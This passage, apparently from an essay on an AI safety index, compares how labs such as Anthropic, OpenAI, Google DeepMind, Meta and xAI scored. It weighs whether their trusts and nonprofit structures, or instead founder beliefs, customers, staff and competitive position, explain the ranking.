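| Anthropic | A trust and the founders | 80% | Before the Seoul pledge | 2.66 | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit | 83% | Before the Seoul pledge | 2.28 | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's board and shareholders | 77% (Google) | Before the Seoul pledge | 2.01 | 2.0 |
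| Meta | Its founder | 67% | After the Seoul pledge | 1.32 | 1.0 |
| xAI | Its founder | Did not sign | After the Seoul pledge | 0.65 | 0.5 |

The two labs with protective structures score highest, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind score almost the same when governance is excluded. Scores for the five ordinary for-profit companies outside the founder-controlled group range from 2.01 for Google DeepMind to 0.33 for Mistral, a difference more than twice the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

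Two protected labs are too few to show much. If legal form made no difference and the order were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places among all nine companies in the Index, a 1 in 10 chance among the five labs in the table, and a 1 in 3 chance among the leading three. How impressive the result is therefore depends on which companies count as a fair comparison. Scoring the same labs again the following year does not help much, because it adds no new cases.

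### What else could explain the ranking

Founders who fear AI are more likely both to set up a trust or charity and to spend money on safety, so the structure itself may have no effect. DeepMind's founders shared that fear but sold their lab to an ordinary corporation, and Google DeepMind's score is much closer to OpenAI's than to Meta's. This suggests that founders' beliefs matter. They evidently do not guarantee careful work, though, since Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and xAI still received a failing score.

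Anthropic's better grade for current harms may also partly reflect who uses Claude. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want reliable products and ask suppliers about security, while OpenAI, Google and Meta serve enormous numbers of consumers, including teenagers. The panel took into account lawsuits against OpenAI and Google over suicides, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

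The effect of staff is harder to separate from the effect of structure. Researchers who care about safety have often preferred to work at Anthropic, where they can press for more testing and openness. If they joined because of the founders, their influence is not an effect of the trust. But if some joined because the trust made the company's mission more believable, their influence is partly an effect of the structure, and a comparison that controlled for staff would underestimate how much the structure matters.

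A lab's position in the race may matter too. Leading labs can afford large safety teams, while those behind are more tempted to skimp on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind led the field for years and have the three highest scores. Artificial Analysis ranked the best models from xAI and Meta above Google's in August 2026, so if position explains the grades, those two labs' grades should rise in the next few editions. However, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause as it was moving into the lead, so success does not always make a lab more careful.

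### Telling structure from culture

Most known delays could have happened without any special structure. OpenAI's own researchers prompted the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic's management chose to postpone its training run, and nobody at OpenAI resisted the two delays that its Safety and Security Committee requested.

The clearest evidence that structure affects conduct would be a case where the committee or the directors chosen by the trust blocked a profitable model until they were satisfied, although the chief executive and most of the staff wanted to release it. A cautious culture could not explain that decision. OpenAI's board went against its staff when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

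Such a refusal may already have happened in private. For outsiders to recognise one, OpenAI would have to publish which models its committee delayed and whether management objected, and Anthropic would have to reveal how the trust's directors voted on disputed releases.

The reverse test is to keep the structure and change the people. If most of Anthropic's founders leave, the trust will still choose a majority of the board. If the company then becomes careless, its earlier caution probably came from the founders. If it stays careful under executives who never shared the founders' fears, there will be much stronger evidence that the trust keeps it careful.
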